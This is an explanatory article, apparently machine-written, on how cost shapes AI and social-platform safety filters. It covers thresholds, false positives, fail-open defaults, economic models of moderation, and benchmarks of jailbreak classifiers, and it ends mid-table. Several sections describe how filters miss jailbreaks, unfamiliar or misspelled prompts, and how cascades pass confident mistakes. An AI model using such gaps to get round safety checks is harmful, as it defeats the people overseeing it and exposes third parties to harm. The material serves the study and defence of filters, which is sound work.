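# How cost shapes AI safety filters: what they block and what they let through

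## What a safety filter does and where money enters its design

A safety filter is a program that checks what people type into an AI service, or what the service is about to answer, and blocks material the company does not allow. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run filters alongside the large language model that writes the answers. They also train the model itself to refuse certain requests. The filter is a separate and usually much smaller program, which the company can adjust without retraining the model. Social media platforms have run similar checks on posts, pictures and videos for about two decades, and call them content moderation.

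Filters cost money to run and annoy customers when they make mistakes, but they can also save money and keep a company out of court. These commercial reasons affect which filters a company builds and how strictly it sets them, and people disagree about whether this helps or hinders the prevention of harm. Platforms have a much longer record on this question than AI services do. Much of the public information about how AI filters work comes from documentation that companies write for outside developers, which describes the tools and recommended settings but reveals little about the settings companies use in their own products.

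### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an AI service how to kill a frozen process on a laptop. An input filter checks the request before the main model answers. Most such filters are classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a text is to belong to a category such as violence or self-harm. OpenAI offers developers a free one that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the filter blocks. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and warns that they may have to recalibrate when it upgrades the underlying model.

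With a threshold of 0.7 for violence, the service allows the laptop question if it scores 0.1 and blocks it if it scores 0.8. The service can also escalate a doubtful request to a more accurate and more expensive classifier, or to a person. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a filter of that name, gives the example of an application that blocks a cyber-abuse request when the filter's confidence is high, but sends a less certain case of regulated advice to a stronger classifier or a queue for human review.

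The service can also reroute the request to a different model. On Claude Opus 5.5, a virology or toxicology question that triggers the biology classifier goes to the less capable Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. If someone tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, no model answers. Anthropic checks everything the model reads on every request, including files and web search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a filter.

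If the request passes, the main model writes its answer and an output filter checks that too. The developer can favor caution by holding back the answer until the check is complete, or favor speed by showing the words as the model produces them and stopping if the filter fires. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes the second option as "Fast but Less Safe" and makes holding back the default. When a filter interrupts Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, mid-answer, the partial text stays and a second model can continue from there (Bricken, Murag and Grace, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Some checks happen outside this sequence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that flag whole accounts and conversations, which the company then assesses.

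### Two kinds of error

A filter can block harmless material (a false positive) or miss harmful material (a false negative). Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces misses but increases wrong blocks, and raising it does the reverse. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error.

The laptop question is a standard example of a wrong block. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) uses the same case, the word "kill" applied to a computer process, to explain how a filter that relies on alarming words makes mistakes. The paper's filter, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.80% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test set of such cases. That is a respectable score on difficult examples, but it doesn't measure how often the filter would wrongly flag ordinary traffic.

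Accuracy also varies a good deal with the kind of harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives results for a version of the free classifier on a scale where 1 means it catches everything harmful and blocks nothing by mistake. The model scored 0.950 on sexual content, 0.673 on instructions for self-harm and 0.637 on threatening harassment. The tests date from 2024, and part of the gap may reflect how many examples of each category the test data contained. Still, a developer who trusts the free tool equally in every category is making a mistake.

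When harmful messages are rare, even an accurate filter can block mostly harmless ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a dangerous category were that rare, a million messages would include 500 harmful ones. A filter that caught 90% of harmful messages and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones (both rates are invented) would stop 450 of the 500 and miss 50. It would also block 9,995 of the 999,500 harmless messages. About 96% of the messages it blocked would be harmless, even though it sorted 99% of all messages correctly.

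A higher threshold only partly solves the problem. Suppose it reduces wrong blocks to 0.1% of harmless messages but lowers the share of harmful messages caught to 70%. The filter now stops 350 harmful messages and about 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly three in four blocks are still wrong, and it misses 150 harmful messages, three times as many as before. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Developers can make wrong blocks less disruptive for users. OpenAI, for example, reroutes some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer, so the user gets a somewhat different answer rather than none.

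### Three commercial motives

Where a company sets the threshold depends partly on what each error costs the company, and the costs come under three heads.

Running cost is the most straightforward. It includes computing for the filter, computing for the main model on whatever passes, and wages for human reviewers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters against weapons-related requests, raised computing costs by 23.7%, and that a cascade later cut the increase to about 1%. In a cascade, a cheap filter checks everything and passes doubtful cases to a more expensive one.

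Revenue is the second motive. Customers who keep running into filters may leave, and a service funded by advertising also has to keep its advertisers. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that many paying users were furious at losing the model they had chosen when ChatGPT began to move emotionally or legally sensitive conversations to a more conservative one.

The third is exposure, meaning lawsuits, fines and bad press. According to OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*, a court has coordinated a group of lawsuits against the company over ChatGPT and mental health into a single California proceeding. Bad press can lead a company to change a filter quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic drew criticism for a filter in Fable 5 that restricted work on developing advanced AI models without notifying users. The company apologised, made the filter visible and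 told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

Commercial and safety filters can use the same mechanism. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends a classifier that detects attempts to manipulate the model. It also recommends a relevance check that flags "How tall is the Empire State Building?" as off-topic and an output check that protects the brand. The guide's main code sample is a filter that detects customers who are about to leave, and the message "I think I might cancel my subscription" triggers it. OpenAI tells developers to start with data privacy and content safety, but the software handles a departing customer and a dangerous request the same way. A classifier checks the message, and the agent stops if the classifier flags it.

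The motives often conflict. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that stopped almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general release by weeks or months. Anthropic argues that an earlier release benefits users, and it also brings in revenue sooner. The crude filter therefore served both safety and sales, but it left people with innocent biology questions with the weaker model. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches in its own testing. It checked that the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement doesn't include a figure for how many it misses.

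None of these accounts includes outside harm, which falls on users or third parties and costs the company little or nothing. A company may still care about this harm, but for reasons other than money.

### When a filter pays for itself

The clearest example of a filter that exists to save money is in OpenAI's documentation for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. *Guardrails and human review* has a sample customer-support agent whose input filter is a second agent that checks whether the user wants help with maths homework. When a user writes "Can you solve 2x + 3 = 11 for me?", the filter blocks the request before the main agent starts. The request is harmless, but a shop has no reason to pay for homework help.

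OpenAI recommends such checks as a fast step before the expensive part of the work, and OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a companion page, suggests putting a lightweight model in front of an expensive one. How much this saves depends on whether the filter runs first. By default, the SDK starts the filter and the main model at the same time, which shortens the wait. If the filter fires, the main model may already have used tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies measure and bill usage. The homework sample turns this parallel mode off.

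The same mistake is possible in OpenAI's Guardrails library, a separate package of ready-made filters. According to the library's *Quickstart*, checks in the "input" stage run in parallel with the model, and only those in the "preflight" stage run before it. A developer going by the names alone could put an off-topic filter in the "input" stage and save very little money.

A short formula shows when a filter that runs first is worth its price. Let m be the cost of one answer from the main model, g the cost of running the filter once, and b the share of requests that the filter blocks. The average cost per request is then

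g + (1 − b)m

Suppose a model costs m per request, and a filter that costs g per request blocks a share b of requests before they reach the model. The filter then saves an average of bm − g per request, so it saves money only if it blocks a larger share of requests than g/m.

If the main model costs 1 cent per answer and the filter costs 0.01 cent per check, the filter breaks even when it blocks 1% of requests. At these invented prices, a million requests cost $10,000 without a filter. A filter that blocks 2% of requests as off-topic reduces the bill to $9,900, while a filter that blocks only the one dangerous request in 2,000 increases it to $10,095.

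At these prices, the imperfect filter from the earlier example costs $100 to run over a million requests. Its 450 correct blocks save $4.50 in computing, and its 9,995 wrong blocks save $99.95, so it comes out $4.45 ahead, almost entirely because of its mistakes. Computing costs alone therefore give no reason to fix those mistakes. In practice, though, wrongly blocked users would rephrase and try again, complain, or cancel, and the risk of losing revenue is a reason to reduce wrong blocks.

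Rerouting and human review make it harder for a filter to save money. If a blocked request goes to a second model at half the price, each block saves only half a cent, and the filter has to block 2% of requests to break even. If one request in 1,000 goes to a reviewer at 50 cents a decision, that adds 0.05 cents to the average request, five times the cost of the filter, which makes human review an obvious place for a company to cut costs.

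Who pays for a blocked request also matters. In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues told Anthropic's customers that the company would not charge them for input that a classifier blocked before any answer began. Anthropic has since started to charge for such blocks in three categories: biology, attempts to copy the model's reasoning, and the development of advanced AI models. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its filters, and that its false positive rates are lowest in these categories. Developers who buy access to Claude now pay for input wrongly blocked in these categories, even though they get no answer.

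A filter saves money by blocking common unwanted requests, so a filter for rare, dangerous ones needs another justification, such as the law, fear of a scandal or a wish to prevent harm. The two can share a budget, though. If one small model can check for both homework and weapons questions in a single pass, the savings from blocking homework questions cover the cost of the pass, and the second check adds almost nothing to it. The formula can't predict whether a model cheap enough for the first job is good at the second, so that has to be tested.

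### When the filter itself breaks

A filter may also fail to run at all, for instance because a developer has mistyped the name of the model behind it. A system fails open if it then lets requests through, and fails closed if it stops them. OpenAI's Guardrails library fails open unless the developer changes a setting, so the program continues and returns the same verdict as it would for a harmless request. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", which is an odd name because engineers normally use the term for a machine that drops into its least dangerous state, like a railway signal that turns red when the power fails. The stricter setting, "Fail-Secure Mode", raises an error instead.

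OpenAI gives no reason for the default, but the obvious commercial one is that a customer's product keeps working when a minor part breaks. This is sensible for the homework filter, where a breakdown wastes a few cents. But when a filter against weapons questions breaks, the same default leaves the product unprotected, possibly without anyone noticing. OpenAI's advice is stricter elsewhere. For authorised cybersecurity work, it tells developers to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable, and several of its code samples for the free moderation service stop with an error when the check can't finish.

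### The older case of platforms

Platforms came to filtering differently. Early web forums relied on volunteers and on owners who deleted what they disliked. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shielded sites from most liability both for what users posted and for taking it down. As Facebook and YouTube grew in the late 2000s, they wrote internal rulebooks and employed reviewers, many through contractors, to judge content that users had reported. During the 2010s, classifiers took over much of the initial review, while advertisers pressed platforms to keep their ads away from objectionable content. Laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 added the threat of large fines. AI companies have since adopted many of the same tools. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, blocklists, user reports, human review and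 appeals, and refers readers to British and Australian online safety law. A post costs a platform almost nothing to host and can earn advertising revenue for as long as it stays up, so removing it usually means giving up income. An AI company, by contrast, pays for computing with every answer, and refusing a request can cost it less than any other response.

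## What economic models predict, and a field test of one assumption

Simple algebra shows how the cost of computing an answer affects the threshold at which a filter blocks, and how far a company that counts only its own costs will set its threshold from the one that would be best for everyone. The derivation uses invented numbers for illustration and doesn't describe any company's actual practice.

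### The threshold that maximises profit

Suppose a filter estimates that a request has probability p of being harmful. Let L be what the company gains by answering a harmless request, in payment and goodwill, which is also what it loses by blocking one. Let c be the cost of computing an answer, and H the company's own loss from answering a harmful request, through lawsuits, fines or bad press. On average, answering brings in

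(1 − p)L − pH − c

and blocking brings in nothing. The company does better to block when this average is negative, which happens when

p > (L − c)/(L + H)

With L = 2, c = 1 and H = 10, the threshold is 1/12, or about 8%. With the same L and H but no cost per post, it would be 2/12, or about 17%, so the computing cost halves the threshold.

Suppose a harmful answer does damage of 100, and the company bears only 10 of it. If the company bore all of it, H would be 100 and the threshold would drop to 1/102, or about 1%. Answering a request with a 5% chance of being harmful earns the company 0.4 on average, so it answers, even though society as a whole loses 4.1 on average. Outside harm therefore leads to under-blocking, and a more accurate classifier doesn't fix this, because the company has already estimated the risk of these requests correctly. A fine or a successful lawsuit would raise H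 and bring the company's loss closer to the full damage.

The same formula that makes a company too lenient with paying users makes it too strict with users who bring in little money. If a free user is worth only 1.1 per answer, the company's threshold falls to 0.1/11.1, or about 0.9%. If L is lower than c, the company would rather block everything, as with the shop assistant that refuses homework questions. But the answer may be worth far more to the user than to the company. If a harmless answer is worth 5 to the two of them together, society's threshold is 4/105, or about 4%, even counting the full damage of 100.

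So far, harmful requests have brought in no money in this model. If violators pay an amount R, the threshold becomes (L − c)/(L + H − R). If they pay the same as everyone else, R = 2, and the threshold rises from 8% to 10%. With R = 6 it is about 17%, and with R = 11 it reaches 100%, so the company would answer requests it knew to be harmful. Meta, Facebook's owner, reportedly required 95% certainty before it banned advertisers suspected of fraud. At these numbers, that threshold would correspond to an R just under 11.

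The formula requires a probability, but classifier scores often aren't probabilities until someone calibrates them. It also treats each request separately, so it doesn't account for repeat attempts. H varies widely between kinds of harm, so a company using the formula would set a different threshold for each.

### Advertising and subscription platforms

Removing one person's posts from a social platform also changes how much everyone else enjoys it. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022) built a model of platforms around this effect in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*.

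In the model, users are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1 by how extreme their posts are. A user at point x gains αx from posting, so extreme users enjoy it more than mild ones. Everyone gains a fixed amount v from reading, minus a penalty for each post more extreme than their own. The platform removes all posts above a cut-off it chooses, and the users who wrote them leave. An advertising platform earns the same amount from every user, so it wants as many as possible. A subscription platform sets a fee and balances it against the number of people who will pay it.

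With v = 0.25 and α = 0.2, values that Liu and colleagues use in one illustration, their formulas imply that an advertising platform with no moderation keeps only the most extreme 47% of users, because reading the site drives the others away. If it removes all content above 0.71 in extremeness, it loses the most extreme 29% of users but keeps or attracts everyone else, so its user base grows to 71%. A subscription platform does best with a much stricter cut-off of 0.41. It then serves the mildest 41% of users at a price of 0.17, which brings in more money than serving the most extreme 22% at 0.21, as it would without moderation.

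Here both platforms moderate, but if users cared more about posting, an advertising platform might still moderate when a subscription platform would not. The fee already keeps mild users off an unmoderated subscription site, and the fairly extreme users who remain gain little from the removal of the worst posts. When a subscription platform does moderate, it does so more strictly than an advertising platform, because it can attract mild users with both a cleaner site and a lower fee.

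A planner who wanted to maximise users' total enjoyment would put the cut-off at 0.61 in this example. By that standard, the subscription platform is too strict and the advertising platform is too lax, since it keeps people whose posts harm other users more than they themselves benefit. But the model leaves out harm to people who never visit the site. If that harm were large, even the subscription platform's cut-off might not be strict enough.

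Liu and colleagues also looked at 103 real platforms. Only two did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Among the rest, those funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive written rules. These results fit the theory, but two platforms are a very small sample, and written rules can differ a lot from enforcement.

Their result about accuracy matters more for safety. In their model, the filter misses some extreme posts and removes some mild ones. A subscription platform always gains from a more accurate filter. An advertising platform may not, even if the better filter is free, provided that users don't mind removal very much. An inaccurate filter lets some of the most extreme users stay, and they bring in as much advertising revenue as anyone else. If users strongly resent removal, the advertising platform wants a perfect filter too. The proof relies partly on numerical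 checks, so the result is best read as a possibility. Still, it gives some reason to doubt an advertising platform that blames its filter's failures on immature technology.

Liu and colleagues claimed in an earlier draft, and again in the version *Marketing Science* published in 2022, that a platform with an imperfect filter may remove more mild content than extreme content. This can happen when the filter is good enough to deter extreme users from joining. Little extreme material is then left to remove, and most removals are mistakes, as when an AI service filters for rare dangerous requests. Removal counts are therefore a poor guide to how much harmful material a service carries.

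### When advertisers dislike the content

Liu and colleagues assume that advertisers pay the same whatever appears beside their ads. *Content Moderation and Advertising in Social Media Platforms* (Madio and Quinn, 2024) drops that assumption. The platform in its model also earns its money from advertising, but advertisers' reputations suffer when the platform hosts content that is lawful but unsafe for brands. Users may like or dislike this content, and they find ads annoying.

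The platform leaves all of it up if

λ ≤ φr

where λ is an advertiser's loss of reputation if nothing comes down, φ is how much users enjoy the unsafe content, and r is what an advertiser earns per user reached. With φ = 0.05 and r = 0.9, the platform does nothing until λ exceeds 0.045. If users dislike the content, φ is negative and the platform always removes some of it.

If moderation is cheap, a platform steadily increases it as advertisers become more sensitive. If moderation is expensive, it rises at first and then falls, because keeping advertisers by lowering prices becomes cheaper than keeping them with a cleaner site.

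Madio and Quinn then compare the platform's choice with the one that maximises the combined welfare of the platform, its advertisers and its users. The platform removes too much when users hardly care about the content but advertisers stand to lose a lot. It tends to remove too little when users strongly like or dislike the content, because removing content they like drives them away, and removing content they dislike would attract more advertisers, whose extra ads would annoy them. These comparisons come from plots at particular parameter values. They also depend on a moral choice about whether to count the pleasure some users take in unsafe content. The main version of the model gives that pleasure no weight, and when Madio and Quinn count it, over-moderation becomes more common.

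They also find, surprisingly, that a tax on advertising revenue reduces moderation, because it lowers the return on attracting advertisers, and that stronger competition between platforms tends to make them laxer. Like the model by Liu and colleagues, theirs leaves out harm to people who are neither users nor advertisers. If that harm were included, platforms would more often moderate too little than too much.

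### Why measured work crowds out unmeasured work

Both platform models treat a company as one person with one aim. In a real company, managers give employees several aims and can measure some much better than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how to pay employees in this situation. In one of their examples, a school that pays teachers by test results may lead them to spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure. Critics of such schemes argue that a fixed salary would be better.

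Suppose an employer can measure one task perfectly and another not at all. The best bonus for the measured task then comes down to

B₁ − dB₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and d is how much effort the worker withdraws from the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one. If the tasks are equally valuable, the best bonus is half the value of the measured work when d is one half, and zero when d is 1, even though the work is valuable and the measurement is perfect.

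Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory is the formal basis for crowding out. It is about employees in general, but it applies well to a team that runs safety filters at a platform or an AI company. The computing bill arrives every month, and customers complain quickly about wrong blocks, but the company may never find out about a missed request that helped someone injure a stranger. If managers reward the team for lower bills and fewer complaints, the theory predicts that the team will put less effort into finding what the filter misses.

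The prediction fails when work on one task makes the other easier. Then d is negative, and a bonus for the measured task increases effort on both. Raising a filter's threshold helps with one task but hurts the other, while a more accurate classifier helps with both. A team trying to please customers by improving its classifier may therefore also catch more harm. Anthropic's cascade, which made its weapons filters much cheaper to run, also helps with both tasks.

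Crowding out also requires something scarce, such as engineers' time or the milliseconds a user will wait. Holmstrom and Milgrom propose putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, and offering strong bonuses only in the first. For filters, this suggests that the people rewarded for cutting costs shouldn't also set the threshold for dangerous requests.

### Does hiding toxic posts cost a platform money?

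The two platform models differ on how users react to unpleasant content. Liu and colleagues assume that it drives users away, so removing it can bring more of them in. Madio and Quinn allow for users who like it, in which case the platform loses part of its audience by removing it.

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on this question, run on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X). In July 2022, the researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension whose description never mentioned toxicity. The extension only recorded what people did for the first two weeks, then also hid toxic posts and comments from 391 randomly chosen participants for the next six. A classifier estimated the share of human raters who would call each text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable,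 and the extension hid everything that scored above 0.3. Hidden posts usually vanished in less than half a second, and the next post moved up to fill the gap.

The extension hid 6.6% of the content and lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. The platforms kept offering both groups equally toxic material, so their recommendation algorithms apparently didn't adapt. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found these changes, relative to the average for each outcome:

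| Outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time per day | 1.3 minutes less (9%) | no clear change | 0.6 minutes less (7%) |
| Ads offered per day | 2.3 fewer (27%) | 0.6 fewer (6%), weak evidence | not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | 30% lower | 25% lower | no clear change |

The researchers estimate that Facebook and Twitter together lost about $440 in advertising revenue over the six weeks. At the 2022 price they use, $6.72 per thousand Facebook ads, 2.3 fewer ads a day cost Facebook about 1.5 cents per user per day. A platform with 100 million such users would lose about $1.5 million a day. The loss would be smaller if advertisers paid more to appear beside cleaner content. The researchers suspect this effect is weak, partly because Twitter's ad prices fell after Elon Musk's takeover in 2022 but had recovered by 2024.

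The evidence that removing toxicity hurts a platform's business is fairly good for Facebook and weaker elsewhere. Under a stricter calculation of statistical uncertainty, the fall in a combined index of engagement remains significant at the 5% level on Facebook but only at the 10% level for the three platforms together. Participants were heavy desktop users, and the extension couldn't filter their phones. The experiment also measured existing users' activity over six weeks, so it can't show whether a cleaner site would attract new users over several years, the effect that drives the model by Liu and colleagues.

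The threshold of 0.3 is also low enough to catch a lot of ordinary rudeness, and the suppliers of such classifiers suggest 0.7 for research on harassment. The estimate therefore mostly measures what a platform loses by removing incivility. A platform that removed only threats or incitement would hide far fewer posts and might lose far less.

Part of the lost time went to competitors. People whose feeds the extension filtered spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, close to the 1.9 minutes that Facebook and YouTube lost combined. A platform that filters toxic content alone therefore loses some of its users' time to rivals, and would probably lose less if a rule bound all of them. The platform also doesn't get the full benefit of filtering. Participants became less toxic toward others, even though the extension didn't change what they wrote. One of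 the researchers concludes in *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025) that platforms may be investing too little in moderation because they ignore such effects on other sites.

Users who engage less aren't necessarily worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, because curiosity made them click on things they didn't enjoy. People also seemed to want more money to read hateful posts again, though not profane ones.

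Reducing toxicity does not always reduce harm. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested a similar filter on 664 desktop users for six weeks. The users' symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. The researchers suggest loneliness as one possible reason. A company that used this kind of filter could therefore lose revenue and also make its users feel worse.

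The commercial cost of a safety measure may also depend on the method. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested algorithms that could reorder, remove or add posts, with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit who kept its extension installed for at least a week. It reports less polarization with no loss of engagement. Polarization and toxicity are different problems, but the result suggests that the cost of hiding posts may not apply to every safety measure.

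### Which assumptions hold for AI services

All of this evidence about users comes from platforms. The threshold formula is the easiest part to apply to AI services, but the meaning of L depends on how customers pay. A developer who pays per use brings in money with every answer, including harmful ones, so R is positive and the threshold rises. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for another question, so answering it costs the company c now and earns money only if it makes the subscriber more likely to renew. The company therefore has a financial reason, unrelated to danger, to limit heavy subscribers.

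Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured a loss of advertising, which can't happen to a service without ads. If the service charges a flat fee, an extra hour of conversation only adds to its expenses. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) argues that an advertising platform can profit from content that harms users if it keeps them on the site. It argues that a subscription service doesn't have this incentive, because people will pay less for a service that harms them. The argument leaves out network effects, where people stay on a service because others do. These probably matter less for a chatbot than for a social network.

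That is encouraging for AI services when the harm would fall on the customer, although customers don't always want protection. ChatGPT subscribers, for example, were angry when their conversations were rerouted. It doesn't help when the harm would fall on someone else. Someone who asks an AI model for help with a scam wants the answer and may well pay more to get it, while the victim isn't a customer.

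The central mechanism in the model by Liu and colleagues is also missing from AI services. A platform can gain users by removing extreme posts that other people would have to read. Most conversations with an AI model are private, so blocking a dangerous request doesn't make the service more pleasant for anyone else. The company's commercial reason to block has to come from running costs or from H, the risk of lawsuits, fines and scandal.

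Businesses that build products on an AI model are roughly comparable to Madio and Quinn's advertisers. A shop doesn't want its assistant to insult customers, and it can switch to another provider. An AI service that sells advertising would face the same pressure from its advertisers. In both cases the pressure is to avoid output that might embarrass a brand, but an AI model can give polite, competent help with a crime without embarrassing anyone until the crime comes to light.

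## Tests of cheap filters against expensive ones

Economic models can't show whether a cheap filter catches as much harm as an expensive one, because that depends on how well the particular classifiers work. Tests on filters for AI services have had mixed results. In one study, cheap filters matched expensive ones on familiar prompts but missed most of the harmful prompts that were unfamiliar. At Anthropic, a redesign cut a filter's cost to a small fraction of the original, and testers found the new version no easier to get past.

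### How a filter that counts words decides

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared filters that run on ordinary processors with language models that need graphics processors (GPUs), the more expensive chips that run most AI. They gathered 43,523 prompts from nine public collections. About 55% were harmful, mostly jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules).

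The cheap filters classify a prompt by its words. In training, the program counts the words, short phrases or letter sequences in each prompt and gives more weight to those that are rare across the whole collection, because common words like "the" carry little information. It then learns from labelled examples how strongly each one indicates that a prompt is harmful. The simplest version adds up these weights for a new prompt and converts the total into a probability that the prompt is harmful.

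In the question about killing a frozen process on a laptop, "kill" might add 1.2 to the harm score, while "frozen", "process" and "laptop" subtract 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1 (these weights are invented). The total is −1.2, which the logistic function converts to a probability of harm of about 23%, so a filter with a 50% threshold lets the question through.

A word that never appeared in the training data doesn't affect the filter's score, however dangerous the word is. If someone uses such words to ask for something harmful, the score depends only on the ordinary words in the request, which may well be typical of harmless prompts. The filter then gives the request a low score.

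### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Majhi and colleagues scored the filters with F1, a measure that combines precision P, the share of blocked prompts that really are harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful prompts that the filter blocks:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

A perfect filter scores 1, and a low value of either P or R pulls the score down. The researchers ran three tests. For the familiar test, they mixed all nine collections and held some prompts back from training. For the unfamiliar test, they trained the filters on four collections and tested them on the other five. For the third, they disguised the familiar prompts by altering the spelling. The table shows two of the five word-counting filters, SVM and LightGBM, and three language models that the researchers trained for the task.

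| Filter | Estimated cost per million prompts | F1, familiar | F1, unfamiliar | F1, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (word counts) | $0.17 | 0.964 | 0.424 | 0.910 |
| LightGBM (word counts) | $2.77 | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 |
| Mamba-130M | $6.80 | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | $7.68 | 0.963 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Gemma-2-2B | $13.54 | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 |

On familiar prompts, LightGBM came within a percentage point of Gemma at about a fifth of the cost, and the simpler SVM did almost as well at about an eightieth. On unfamiliar prompts, none of the five cheap filters scored above 0.43, and LightGBM caught only 26% of the harmful ones.

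Majhi and colleagues acknowledge a serious flaw in the unfamiliar test. It contains 3,196 harmful prompts and only 100 harmless ones, so a filter that blocked everything would score 0.985, better than any filter in the table. Low scores still show that a filter missed harmful prompts, but high scores are much less informative. Mamba scored 0.981 despite wrongly blocking 42 of the 100 harmless prompts.

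The more expensive filters also got worse. Gemma missed a third of the harmful prompts and DeBERTa missed about half. But when the researchers trained Gemma on the mixture of all nine collections, its score on the same test rose from 0.795 to 0.997. Some of that gain probably came from memorization, since the mixture was a random sample that likely included many of the test prompts. An appendix reports that LightGBM scored 0.991 on this test too, apparently after the same training. Mamba may have had a similar advantage, because the researchers used a single trained version of it for all three tests and don't specify which collections it learned from. The results therefore reflect the filters' familiarity with the prompts more than their price.

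Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found the same weakness in a more sophisticated filter, one that reads a language model's internal signals. He trained it on 18 collections of prompts. In an ordinary test, the filter scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When he left out one collection at a time during training and tested the filter on it, the figure fell to 91.2%. Across four language models, the ordinary test overstated performance by 8 to 16.5 percentage points. Many of the collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a filter could do well by recognising a collection's style without learning anything about harm. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time.

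### Why a cascade can't repair a confident mistake

A cascade is supposed to make up for a weak first stage. Majhi and colleagues built one called GuardChain, which checks a prompt against a list of fixed patterns and then scores it with LightGBM. GuardChain blocks prompts that score above 0.65, lets through those that score below 0.35, and sends those in between to Mamba.

Sending uncertain prompts to a second filter works if the first stage's mistakes get scores in the uncertain range. A harmful prompt that scores 0.45 gets a second look, but one that scores 0.05 goes straight to the main model, however good the next filter is. On the unfamiliar prompts, the pattern list and LightGBM together would have let through 2,307 of the 3,196 harmful ones, or 72%. The paper describes all of these as confident mistakes, which is slightly too strong, since Mamba later caught 397 of them and they must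 have been passed on to it. The other 1,910, about 60% of all the harmful prompts, got through the whole cascade. Adding Mamba raised F1 from 0.435 to 0.573, well short of the 0.981 that Mamba scored alone.

Widening the band of doubtful scores improves the cascade's results. With a band from 0.45 to 0.55, the cascade scored only 0.478. But a wider band sends more prompts to the expensive stage, which reduces the saving, and a prompt that scores close to zero won't reach that stage until the band covers almost all scores.

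On disguised text, the cheap filter LightGBM scored 0.948 and the more expensive Gemma only 0.687, perhaps because short letter sequences often survive a change of spelling. But in two appendices LightGBM scores only about 0.35 on disguised prompts. The most likely explanation is that the higher score comes from a version trained on disguised examples and the lower one from a version trained on clean text. If so, the result again depends on whether the filter was trained on similar text, and a new disguise could defeat LightGBM.

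The cost figures are rough because Majhi and colleagues timed the filters on their own machines and multiplied the times by Amazon's rental prices, which assumes the rented machines are never idle. All the prompts were in English.

### How Anthropic made a filter cheaper and kept it strong

Anthropic's first weapons filter added about 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) say in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this limited where the company could use it. They work at Anthropic and were testing their own product, but they report the intermediate designs as well as the final one.

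The earlier filter checked requests and answers separately, and testers had found ways past it. The team first replaced it with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request, which raised the cost by 50%. They then introduced a cascade of two language models, and finally replaced the smaller model with a much simpler program called a probe.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious failures per 1,000 test queries | Production traffic refused |
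|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

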